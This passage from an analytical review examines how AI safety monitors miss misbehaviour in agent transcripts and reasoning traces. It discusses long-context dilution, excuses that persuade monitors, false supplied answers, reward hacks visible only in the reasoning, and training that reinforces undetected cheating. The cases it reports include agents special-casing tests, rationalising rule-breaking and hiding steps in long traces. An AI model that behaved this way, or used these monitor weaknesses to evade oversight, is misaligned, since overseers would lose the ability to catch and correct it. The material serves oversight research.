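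This would explain why reminders help with obvious commands, but not why they fail with subtle ones. A monitor could remember what to look for and still not recognise a subtle command.

### Finding a fact and judging conduct

Long-context tests usually plant a fact in a long text and ask the model to find it. The three monitors in the 800,000-token experiment scored very differently on a test of this kind at 1 million tokens: 78.3% for Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Anthropic figures in AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a commentator's March survey, called Opus 4.6 the only model that stayed highly reliable at that length. Yet Opus 4.6 also missed at least twice as many dangerous actions in the long transcripts, so a good retrieval score is not enough to qualify a model as a monitor.

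A retrieval question specifies what to find, whereas a monitor's question is more like "Did the agent do anything harmful?", which may share no words with the evidence. In the shipping trace, the evidence is a remark about a weight, a country and a price. *Literature Review*, which summarizes the study by Hong and colleagues, reports that accuracy fell faster with length when the question and the evidence were less similar.

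Monitors also do better when they have something definite to compare against. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gave eight monitors the correct answers to the problems whose solutions they were checking. The monitors then caught many more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but they did no better at catching faulty reasoning that ended in a right answer, even though their instructions stated that a right answer does not imply sound reasoning. Special-casing a test resembles faulty reasoning that ends in a right answer, because the test passes.

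This distinction fits the remedies' mixed results better than dilution or poor elicitation does alone. Reminders and training helped with commands that would look out of place anywhere. But disabling a firewall may be harmless or dangerous depending on what the user asked for, perhaps hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier. The monitor then has to find two passages that are far apart and work out that they conflict, and a reminder to look for dangerous actions doesn't point it to either passage.

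Newer models may well be better at finding relevant passages in long text. In Anthropic's figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% on the retrieval test and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, scored 65.1%. It is less clear whether judgment has improved as quickly. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.4-mini passed 8 of 10 runs of a code audit with about 11,000 characters of context, but only 3 of 10 with about 299,000. With so few runs, that difference could be chance. The spring results on Opus 4.6 also remain relevant, since Anthropic was still using that model for one of its two internal monitors in August.

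### From agent sessions to a chain of thought

The 6,000-word shipping trace is about 8,000 tokens long. The harmless activity in Martin and Roger's main experiment was a hundred times longer, so their result applies directly to a monitor that reads a whole working session, and much less to one that reads a single chain of thought. Chen and colleagues' experiment covers the length of the shipping trace, and the average classifier lost 29 points by 4,096 words. But those classifiers are small models, trained and tested almost entirely on short text, and one of them, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, lost only about 2 points over the same range. A frontier monitor might lose just as little, but neither experiment measured this.

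In both experiments the researchers also added the surrounding text. It came from other coding sessions or encyclopedia articles, so no model had written it while working towards the harmful step. An inserted command interrupts what the agent was doing, which probably makes it easier to notice than a sentence that follows naturally from the one before. Real reasoning may also return to the same choice several times and give the monitor more to find. Chen and colleagues found that filler on the same topic as the harmful passage raised the catch rate by about 2 to 4 points compared with random filler, so related text does not necessarily hide a step better. But their related text was harmless encyclopedia prose that gave no reason to think the harmful passage was acceptable.

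## Can a sound-looking argument mislead a monitor that has read the step?

The filler in those experiments did not defend the harmful passage, but a model often defends its own choice in the text around it. The shipping agent did this with its excuse about a temporary placeholder, and a monitor that believes the excuse has misjudged the choice.

Researchers can study this kind of mistake without waiting for a model to misbehave. They can use physics solutions that contain a false step but still reach the right answer, much like a special-cased test.

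### False steps that lead to right answers

For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models numbered their steps, and the researchers inserted no errors. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two AI models debated all 237, and the lead author settled the disagreements. By this standard, 130 solutions were sound throughout, 83 ended in a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

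Eight monitors read the solutions and judged whether each contained an error. Their balanced accuracy averaged 63.7% without the correct answer and 79.6% when the researchers supplied it and told them it was correct.

The monitors' error catch rate rose by 29.9 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers but fell by 8.3 points on the 24 with right answers. With so few cases, the true change on those 24 could be anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3.

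A monitor that has the correct answer can spot a wrong one by comparing the two. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well this comparison would do on its own. It would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions (77.6%) with no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be 88.8%, well above the monitors' average, but it can't catch the other 24 faulty solutions because their final answers are correct.

It is reasonable for a monitor to flag a solution less often when its answer is known to be right. In this collection, 16% of solutions with right answers contained an error, compared with 45% of all solutions. But the monitors relied on the supplied answer even when it was false. The researchers gave seven of the monitors 82 wrong-answer solutions and labeled each wrong answer as correct, without changing the solutions. The monitors flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when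 given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when given no answer.

The monitors were misled even about errors they could find. In 177 cases, a monitor given no answer had identified exactly the first false step. The monitors passed 98 of those 177 solutions as free of errors when the researchers told them the wrong answer was correct, but only 2 when given the true answer. The more capable monitors were also misled. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the faulty solutions when it had no answer and 19% when it had the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

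The researchers also tried the opposite, pairing 50 sound solutions with a wrong answer and calling it correct. The rate at which monitors flagged these solutions rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new flags identified a step in the middle of the reasoning as the error, although those steps were sound by the researchers' standard. A monitor can apparently detect a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer and then attribute it to a sound step, so even a detailed explanation may not show how the monitor reached its verdict.

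A coding agent's test results can influence a monitor in the same way as the supplied answer. A monitor that treats a passing test as proof may excuse the sentence about Norway for much the same reason that these monitors excused false steps they could otherwise find. This can happen without anyone falsifying the tests or the answers. When Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions, they judged the official answer wrong or physically meaningless in 16.

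The 24 right-answer solutions are weaker evidence about serious misbehaviour, because a decisive step matters by definition and most of these errors didn't affect the answer. A monitor that passes a solution with a corrected slip has arguably done nothing wrong. In eight solutions, the model either corrected the mistake or abandoned the approach that contained it. Seven more had errors in side claims, and seven had slips in algebra or arithmetic that didn't affect the result. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of these, the question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin falls when the player adds a mute. The model correctly answered that it falls, but its argument was about amplitude.

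Invalid reasoning can look sound even when a model has no reason to hide anything. For *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on only valid solutions to artificial arithmetic problems, then checked the models' traces with a program. On problems as long as the longest in training, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% did. Just over half of those invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, so the program could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem. Usually, a step used the wrong quantity. In the paper's example, two different quantities both equal 21, so a step that mixes them up still produces the right total. These models are far simpler than a frontier agent, but the example shows why a monitor needs to see the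 task as well as the trace.

### Arguments for breaking a rule

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied text that includes an argument for overlooking its flaws, which honest mistakes usually lack. They trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to make one kind of choice and then gave it written rules that required the opposite.

They did this in five settings. In one, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and the later rules were to consider the user's intent and the risks of answering. The other four involved everyday choices, either between a safe option and a gamble or between a reward now and a larger one later. For each choice, they trained one copy of the model towards each option, then gave that copy rules favouring the other.

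Over ten rounds of training, the models broke the rules more and more often. In their traces, they increasingly misread the rules or played down the harm, so that the forbidden choice seemed to comply. In one trace, a model justified writing a racist essay by claiming it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help fight racism. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the traces from 1 (genuine reasoning) to 5 (pure rationalisation), and the average rating rose steadily. One of the researchers also rated 50 traces, matching the judge's score on 27 and coming within one point of it on 46.

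Howe and Carroll point out that a rationalisation can accurately record how the model reached its answer, since the model may have reasoned towards a fixed conclusion from the start. So an overseer can't solve the problem just by making sure traces are faithful.

Howe and Carroll then tested whether these traces would mislead a monitor. Their monitor was Llama 3 8B Instruct without the extra training, and they asked it whether each answer followed the spirit of the rules. It judged every case twice, once with only the rules and the answer, and once with the trace as well. They counted the cases where the monitor correctly flagged a violation without the trace but approved the answer after reading it. The number of these cases increased over training in all five settings.

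The rules and the answer were the same both times, so the trace must have changed the verdict, unless the monitor's verdicts varied at random. This is strong evidence that reading a trace can mislead a monitor. It is less clear that the traces became more persuasive during training, because the models broke the rules more often in later rounds and so gave the monitor more violations to misjudge. If traces changed the verdict on one violation in five throughout training, a rise from 10 violations to 50 would increase the misjudged cases from 2 to 10, even though the traces were no more persuasive.

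The count also leaves out cases where the monitor missed a violation in the answer but caught it after reading the reasoning trace. The experiment therefore doesn't show that this monitor would do better overall without traces.

The researchers' prompts may also have encouraged rationalisation. In the four everyday settings, they asked the model what it thought was the right answer before it went through the rules. When they removed that request and told the model to follow the rules rigorously, it generally complied more often, though rationalisation still increased with training in most settings. They ran each experiment only once, with about 60 test questions per setting.

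The problem almost disappeared when Howe and Carroll replaced the small Llama monitor with a better one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The traces misled Gemini in only 0 to 2 of 60 cases, and the number did not rise with training. In one of these cases, the rules required the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the trained model chose the immediate reward and argued that it might not need the larger reward in a year. Gemini reasoned through the case and accepted the argument.

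This result is encouraging but limited. Even 0 misleading traces out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The monitor was also considerably more capable than the 8-billion-parameter model it judged, and a developer that uses its strongest model as the agent has no stronger model to monitor it. Howe and Carroll raise this concern, but their experiment can't settle it.

Other evidence suggests that small monitors have trouble with rationalisations. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looked at models that justified a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe on its internal activity detected this about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole trace.

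### Is a stronger monitor too expensive?

Howe and Carroll don't regard the better monitor as a full solution, because they think running a larger model with reasoning enabled on everything would cost too much. They add that frontier companies normally use monitors much smaller than the models being monitored, citing a 2023 paper on Llama Guard, a small safety classifier.

Their own experiment gives some reason to doubt this. The monitor that resisted nearly all of the rationalisations was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in Google's Gemini 2.5 family.

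AI developers now use powerful models as monitors, at least for monitoring after the fact. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's two internal monitors in August 2026 ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, both large models. When GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's most powerful model, the company used it to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with access to everything the agent saw, did and wrote.

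Cost still matters, but it can limit how much a monitor reads rather than how capable the monitor is. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk because of hacking incidents that all happened in traffic it samples at a rate of only 0.2%.

When a check runs before each action, the agent has to wait for the result. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, chose a small model that does some reasoning for these checks. It found that models with less reasoning were not always faster, because a model that had difficulty interpreting an action could take longer and use more tokens to produce a worse answer.

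Anthropic uses a mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a similar check in its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, then reasons only about the actions it flagged. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the check uses a small number of extra tokens per action, which users on those plans no longer pay for. The company can evidently absorb this cost, at least for a model of this size.

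Using a cheap monitor to decide which cases a stronger one should read can save money. Howe and Carroll warn that this fails if a rationalisation convinces the cheap monitor, because it then won't pass the case on. Anthropic's design avoids part of this problem by showing both stages of its classifier only what the user wrote and the actions the agent wants to take. It withholds the outputs of the agent's tools, and it withholds the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision.

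But a monitor can excuse a dangerous action without any help from the agent. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier's first stage missed 6.6% of them and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the reasoning stage reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the share of missed actions to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something in the session for the user's permission. For example, it might mistake a request to clean up a proposed code change for permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

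In these cases the classifier had seen the action and judged it acceptable, as a monitor does when it accepts the placeholder excuse, but the classifier had come up with the justification itself. Withholding the agent's reasoning can't prevent that. Anthropic says it tried changing the classifier's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Cases where the monitor needs the reasoning

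Withholding the reasoning from a monitor also removes evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The monitor loses less when the actions often reveal the problem by themselves.

Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, examined this in 1,095 reward hacks by an agent working on command-line coding tasks. They called a hack reasoning-dependent if a monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions caught it, but another that read only the actions missed it. Of the hacks, 251 (about 23%) were reasoning-dependent. The rest were mostly visible in the agent's actions.

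The shipping hack probably belongs to the 77%, because the agent's code contains a fixed price for one parcel to Norway. A monitor that reads the code change can spot the hack without the sentence in which the agent announces it. Suppose instead that the agent leaves out the surcharge for heavy parcels because it has noticed that no test checks it. The code would then look like an ordinary, simple price calculation, and the clearest sign of cheating would be the agent's remark that nobody will test heavy parcels.

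The data fit this distinction. Of the hacks where the agent did hollow or partial work, 34% were reasoning-dependent, compared with 9% of those where it tampered with something, such as the program or measurement used to check its work. An action-only monitor may therefore do well against tampering but still miss many of the hacks where the agent leaves work undone.

The 23% figure depends on the action-only monitor and the false-alarm rate. When Shiromani and Richter varied these, it ranged from 9.7% to 43.7%. A hack counts as reasoning-dependent only if a monitor caught it with the reasoning available, so the figure leaves out hacks that no monitor could detect from either the actions or the reasoning. The researchers also excluded runs where a command named the exploit outright. Including them would have raised the share of hacks visible from actions alone.

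In the reasoning-dependent cases, changing only the wording of the reasoning reduced one monitor's catch rate by about 92 percentage points. But these cases make up only 23% of the collection, so they reduce the pooled catch rate, the rate over all the hacks together, by much less:

0.23 × 92 ≈ 21 points

In a random sample of 150 hacks, the researchers measured a 25-point drop in the monitor's pooled catch rate, to 73%. Part of the drop came from the monitor also missing a few hacks that were visible in the actions. A developer who saw only the pooled rate might conclude that the monitor had become somewhat worse at catching every kind of hack, when it had become nearly useless for those that required it to read the reasoning.

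A pooled catch rate can be misleading even if nobody has changed the wording. Suppose 77% of hacks are visible in the actions and the other 23% can be detected only from the reasoning. If a monitor catches 95% of all hacks, including every visible one, its catch rate r on the other 23% satisfies 0.77 + 0.23r = 0.95. This makes r about 78%, so the monitor misses more than one in five of the hacks that only the reasoning reveals.

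The physics experiment shows the same effect. When the monitors received the correct answers, their overall catch rate on the 107 faulty solutions rose from 61.9% to 83.6%. But they improved only on the 83 solutions with wrong answers, which they could reject without following the argument. The overall rate does not show this because those solutions made up most of the set.

Shiromani and Richter recommend reporting the catch rate on reasoning-dependent cases separately, which requires a lot of data. A set of 100 hacks would contain about 23 such cases, and a 90% catch rate measured on 23 cases has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. A developer would need about 435 hacks to get 100 reasoning-dependent cases.

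### When live agents cheated

The results were much more reassuring when Shiromani and Richter tested new runs by Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek models. They told the agents to cheat on 27 coding tasks and to describe their work as if it were honest. The agents produced 127 hacks that passed the tests without doing the intended work. The researchers set the monitor's threshold separately for each agent, using the scores it gave that agent's honest solutions. The monitor caught all 127 hacks, and still caught 124 after the researchers reworded the reasoning.

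Calibration probably explains some of this. The monitor gave nearly all honest solutions a score close to zero, so a score only slightly above that was enough for a flag. These low thresholds produced false-alarm rates of 8% for Claude Opus and DeepSeek and 26% for GPT-5.4, above the 5% target. At slightly higher thresholds, the false-alarm rate fell to between 0% and 2%, and the monitor still caught 123 of the 127 hacks (about 97%).

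The agents also cheated in ways that were easy to see. A monitor that read only their actions flagged 126 of the 127 hacks, so only one depended on the reasoning by the original definition. The experiment shows that a well-calibrated monitor can catch the kind of cheating these agents produced, but it had too little reasoning-dependent cheating to test how well the monitor handles that kind.

Shiromani and Richter also looked at a looser category of 16 hacks whose actions seemed only mildly suspicious. The monitor caught all 16 too, but 13 only narrowly. A somewhat higher threshold, or an agent whose honest work looked more suspicious, could have let several through. These agents had no feedback from the monitor, so these results don't show whether training against one would teach them to write more convincing traces.

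### Persuasion and length

None of these studies varies the length of a trace while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much of a monitor's error comes from plausible content and how much from the amount of text. The physics experiment with false answers comes closest to isolating plausibility. The monitors read the same solution each time and only the supplied answer changed, so length can't explain the change in their verdicts. However, the experiment made the conclusion look right without adding an argument for accepting the false step.

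Howe and Carroll's control removes the whole trace, so it eliminates the argument but also shortens the input. Length is unlikely to be the main cause of the monitor's errors, because responses during training were limited to 1,024 tokens. But even a few hundred words of irrelevant text might distract a small monitor. The researchers didn't test this, which they could have done by replacing the trace with neutral text of the same length.

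The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's decision to withhold its agent's messages. The classifier performed worse on the test set of overreaching actions when Anthropic gave it the agent's messages and the tool outputs. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. Because Anthropic added the messages and outputs together, its test can't distinguish these two explanations.

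*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested four models as graders of answer quality. Three tended to prefer a padded version of an answer to the original, while Claude slightly preferred the original. All four usually recognised when a longer answer was better because it was more complete, so a model can prefer longer text and still be able to judge content.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score other models' answers during training, on right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. One older model, DeBERTa, picked the right solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. Four newer models did better when the right solution was concise. Among these, the difference was largest for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which picked the right solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. An overseer therefore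 can't assume that extra text will make every monitor more lenient. The verbose solutions also contained more explanation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

An overseer could separate the two effects by giving a monitor four versions of the same cheating trace. Two would be short and two long, and one of each would include the excuse while the other had neutral text of the same length in its place. For the shipping trace, the suspicion scores might look like this:

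| Length of trace | Without the excuse | With the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 80 | 50 |
| 6,000 words | 60 | 12 |

In this invented example, extra length alone lowers the score by 20 points and the excuse alone lowers it by 30. If the two effects added up, the long trace with the excuse would score 30. Its score of 12 would mean that the excuse lowers the score more in a long trace, perhaps because the monitor has more trouble finding the facts that contradict it. The overseer would also need to run the same four versions of honest traces, since a monitor that gives every long trace a lower score might only need a different threshold.

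## Does longer reasoning help the monitor on balance?

A long trace gives a monitor more text to search, but it may also contain evidence that a short one would leave out. If the shipping agent had written 200 words instead of 6,000, it might have added the fixed price for Norway without mentioning it in its reasoning, leaving no sentence for the monitor to find.

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a set of tests for how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. They found that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable, as Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*

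### The tests and their score

In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by planting an answer, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. In a process test, every solution to a problem has to follow one of a few known routes, such as using a particular theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence that the model used one of them. An outcome-property test uses tasks where the result shows something about how the model behaved. In an example from Engels and colleagues, a coding task has no honest solution, so a model whose code passes the unit tests must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of the cheating.

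The score, g-mean², is the catch rate multiplied by the share of honest cases that the monitor passes. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and passes 90% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

Two monitors with the same score can have very different false-alarm rates. A monitor with a 73% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate also scores 0.72. On the 9,900 honest tasks in the earlier example, it would produce 99 false alarms, while the monitor with the 80% catch rate would produce 990.

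Intervention tests need to correct for the times a model would have chosen the planted answer without the hint. Suppose a model picks option B 80% of the time with a hint and 30% of the time without it. The hint accounts for about 50 of those 80 percentage points, so researchers should expect the monitor to attribute about five in eight of the B answers to the hint.

Developers who use these tests now treat output length as a confounder, because it could make one model look more monitorable than another. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, an AI company that releases open-weight models, compared its Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash at similar output lengths and still found large differences. When the prompt attributed a planted answer to an authority figure, Beam scored about 0.90 and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.5 to 0.6. Both scored low when the monitor had to notice that the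 model had changed an ethical judgment to agree with the user.

Engels and colleagues could not match lengths in this way. They compared Gemma 4 with DiffusionGemma, which drafts and revises many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. DiffusionGemma wrote less on every test, yet the two models were similarly monitorable. DiffusionGemma might be more monitorable than Gemma 4 at equal length, or length might matter little on these tests.

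The question matters in practice because newer models may write shorter reasoning. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, that model gives monitors less evidence mainly because it uses fewer reasoning tokens.

### Getting one model to explain more

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions about mathematics, science and ethics. It used eight kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, a tick mark and an invitation to use unauthorised information.

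To study length, they tested one of the models, Qwen3-4B, with four methods that reduced the number of tokens and four that encouraged more reflection. When outputs were longer, the model tended to acknowledge the cue more often (a correlation of 0.63) and conceal the cue's influence less often (−0.63). The monitor also missed cue-driven answers less often.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. If each method counts as one data point, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The methods also differ in more than the length of reasoning they produce, since asking a model to criticise its own answer changes the content of its reasoning.

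The measures of concealment and escape also fall whenever the model follows fewer cues, even if the monitor is no better. Suppose a monitor always misses 10% of cue-driven answers. If longer reasoning reduces those answers from 30 in every 100 to 15, escapes fall from 3 to 1.5. Longer outputs were indeed associated with fewer switches to the cued answer (−0.53). The acknowledgement rate avoids this problem because it includes cases where the model kept its original answer.

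The monitor also raised many false alarms, flagging cases where the model had kept its answer. These false alarms made up 54.7% of all cases for Qwen3-14B and an average of 58.7% for Qwen3-30B, and the highest figure for a single cue was 65.2%. Because these are shares of all cases, the false-alarm rate among cases where the model kept its answer must be higher.

That makes the low escape rates, which averaged 1.2% to 3.6% for the six models, much less impressive. If a model follows a fifth of the cues, a monitor that flags nine in ten outputs at random will let only 2% of cases escape. The monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which resisted nearly all the rationalisations in Howe and Carroll's experiment. Its instructions there were different, but a general tendency to flag outputs may partly explain that result.

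### Training models to write less

Every token adds expense and delay, so developers have good reason to train models to reason briefly. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how this training affects monitoring. They trained three small models on competition mathematics, using three ways to discourage length. One cut off any response that passed a fixed limit, another gave the model a target length, and the third rewarded correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

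On questions where the model might adjust its advice to please the user, monitoring worked almost as well after training. No trained model's score fell more than 0.08 below that of its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. A model can admit this kind of influence in one sentence, and even the shortest traces began by summarising the user's profile.

The result was different on medical questions, where the researchers added a remark that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured a particular wrong answer. The score fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models, but by more than 0.2 for all three models when the prompt asked for only 512 tokens of reasoning. For Qwen3-4B it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

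These losses depended more on how far training had shortened a model's traces compared with their original length than on how long the traces ended up. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with the fixed cut-off, but it scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A model that normally needs 3,000 tokens probably has to leave out more when it writes 800 than a model that normally needs 1,000.

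The shortened traces hid the influence in two ways. Some left out the remark about other doctors. With the 512-token target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the remark in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Other traces kept the remark but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on clinical grounds, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". For Qwen3-4B, the share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. Forcing a model to be brief can therefore make rationalisation more common.

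Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured faithfulness, by asking whether a trace helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If the observer's accuracy is a₀ without the trace and a₁ with it, the measure is:

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

If a trace improves an observer's accuracy from 60% to 72%, the observer has gained 12 of a possible 40 points, so the trace scores 30%. This measure fell significantly in 11 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the trained models answered less consistently. For example, Olmo3-7B originally predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. After training with a medium length target, it predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for prediabetic patients and about a quarter of its answers for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk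 factor, but glucose no longer determined the answer, so even a more careful reader couldn't reliably predict the answer from it.

Shortening the traces did not always make them less faithful. One method shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised their faithfulness score from 29.8% to 33.1%. Earlier studies of length penalties also had mixed results. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues found that a penalty reduced it in toy tasks.

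### Rewarding length for its own sake

If length itself helped, training a model to write more should make it easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested this on a small coding model that had first been trained to conceal its cheating. The experiment rewarded one copy for every token of reasoning and another for reasoning that made its output easier to predict. It then compared versions of the two with traces of nearly equal length. The last column below is the catch rate multiplied by the share of honest cases passed.

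| Coding model | Average trace | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 53 tokens | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| Rewarded for length | 233 tokens | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.04 |
| Rewarded for informative reasoning | 237 tokens | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

Making the traces more than four times as long did almost nothing by itself to raise the catch rate. The comparison is imperfect because the length-rewarded model cheated on 64% of tasks and the other model on 27%, so the two catch rates cover different cheats. But the result was similar for a customer-support model that denied product defects. A length reward tripled its traces to 374 tokens and left the catch rate at about 39%. Rewarding informative reasoning raised the catch rate to 93% and kept the traces near their original length, at 122 tokens.

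Rewarding length did work in one setting, where it was competitive with rewarding informative reasoning after the researchers had trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly. That training may have made the model leave out working it would otherwise have written down, and rewarding length probably restored some of it. Even then, most of the extra length was unnecessary. On difficult science questions, rewarding informative reasoning recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the token savings.

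Allowing longer reasoning during training can make a model less monitorable. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different limits on response length. Its average monitorability score across several subjects was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with 8,192, although the model solved slightly more problems with the higher limit. The largest drop was on questions about code, from 0.47 to 0.30. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the higher limit encouraged diffuse or redundant reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only one small model, and the limit may have changed its reasoning in other ways.

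*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether trace length is related to monitorability in models that run their layers repeatedly before writing each token. Across 32 comparisons, changes in trace length correlated only weakly with changes in monitorability (0.25), and the correlation was not statistically significant. But trace length hardly changed in most tasks, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect.

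### Why the findings can all be right

Problem difficulty explains part of the disagreement. Models often write more when they struggle, and the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on harder problems. A comparison across problems could therefore make longer traces look harder to monitor, even if more reasoning about any given problem would help the monitor.

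The content of the additional text also matters. Each new passage an agent writes while working on the task is another chance for it to mention what it is doing. It has fewer such chances when it is repeating a calculation or defending a decision.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) provides some evidence that omissions can be due to chance. Researchers had models answer the same hinted questions many times and measured the chance that at least one attempt acknowledged the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance was close to 90% for gemma-3-4b-it after 16 attempts, but stayed below 50% for two other models. For hints given through metadata or black squares, more attempts made little difference. Additional reasoning can reveal an influence that a model sometimes mentions, but it won't help much if the model almost never mentions it.

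An invented example shows how these effects combine with the monitor's difficulty in searching long text. Suppose each 500-word passage of real work has an independent 10% chance of containing a remark that reveals the cheating, repeated text never does, and the monitor is less likely to detect a remark as the trace grows.

| Trace | Chance of a revealing remark | Chance the monitor notices it | Chance of a catch |
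|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words of work | 19% | 95% | 18% |
| 10,000 words of work | 88% | 70% | 61% |
| 20,000 words of work | 99% | 45% | 44% |
| 1,000 words of work, 9,000 of repetition | 19% | 70% | 13% |

Longer reasoning helps the monitor at first because the model becomes much more likely to make a revealing remark. Once a remark is nearly certain, further text mostly makes it harder to find. Repeated text makes a remark harder to find from the start, without making one more likely.

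Many of the experiments that favour longer reasoning used traces of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, which are relatively easy to search. Length hurt monitors most in agent sessions of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Both sets of results could therefore be consistent, with longer reasoning helping the monitor up to some length and hurting it beyond that.

When a step is buried, the agent has by definition written the revealing remark, so the second column of the table is 100% and the monitor's chance of catching the step falls from 95% to 70% to 45% as the trace grows. More text can still help if the agent returns to the subject or explains it more clearly, but it can't provide the main benefit, which is getting the agent to write down a step it would otherwise leave out. Guan and colleagues' score doesn't separate buried steps from unwritten ones, because it counts a miss the same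 way whether the monitor overlooked the evidence or the trace lacked it.

The average is an even worse guide to traces written to mislead. In ordinary traces, length partly reflects how much work the model did, and so how much evidence there is. A model writing to mislead a monitor could add text that contains no evidence, or more excuses like the temporary placeholder. To find out whether length helps the monitor catch buried steps, an overseer would have to measure its catch rate at several lengths, using only traces that contain a decisive step.

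## Would training teach a model to write such traces?

Training alone can teach a model to write misleading traces, without any plan to mislead on the model's part, if its reward depends on a monitor's verdict.

### How a monitor's verdict shapes the trace

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times. Training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and makes the text of above-average attempts, including the reasoning, more likely. Suppose the shipping agent makes eight attempts. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and the monitor doesn't flag it, and 0 otherwise.

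| What the agent did | Attempts | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the function | 2 | 1 | +0.625 |
| Tried honestly and failed | 2 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Special-cased the test, and the monitor flagged it | 3 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Special-cased the test, and the monitor passed it | 1 | 1 | +0.625 |

Training reinforces the undetected cheat exactly as much as it reinforces each real repair. Open cheating becomes rarer over many rounds, but whether undetected cheating or real repair replaces it depends on how often the agent produces each and how easy each is to learn. If the function were impossible to repair, only the undetected cheat would earn any reward.

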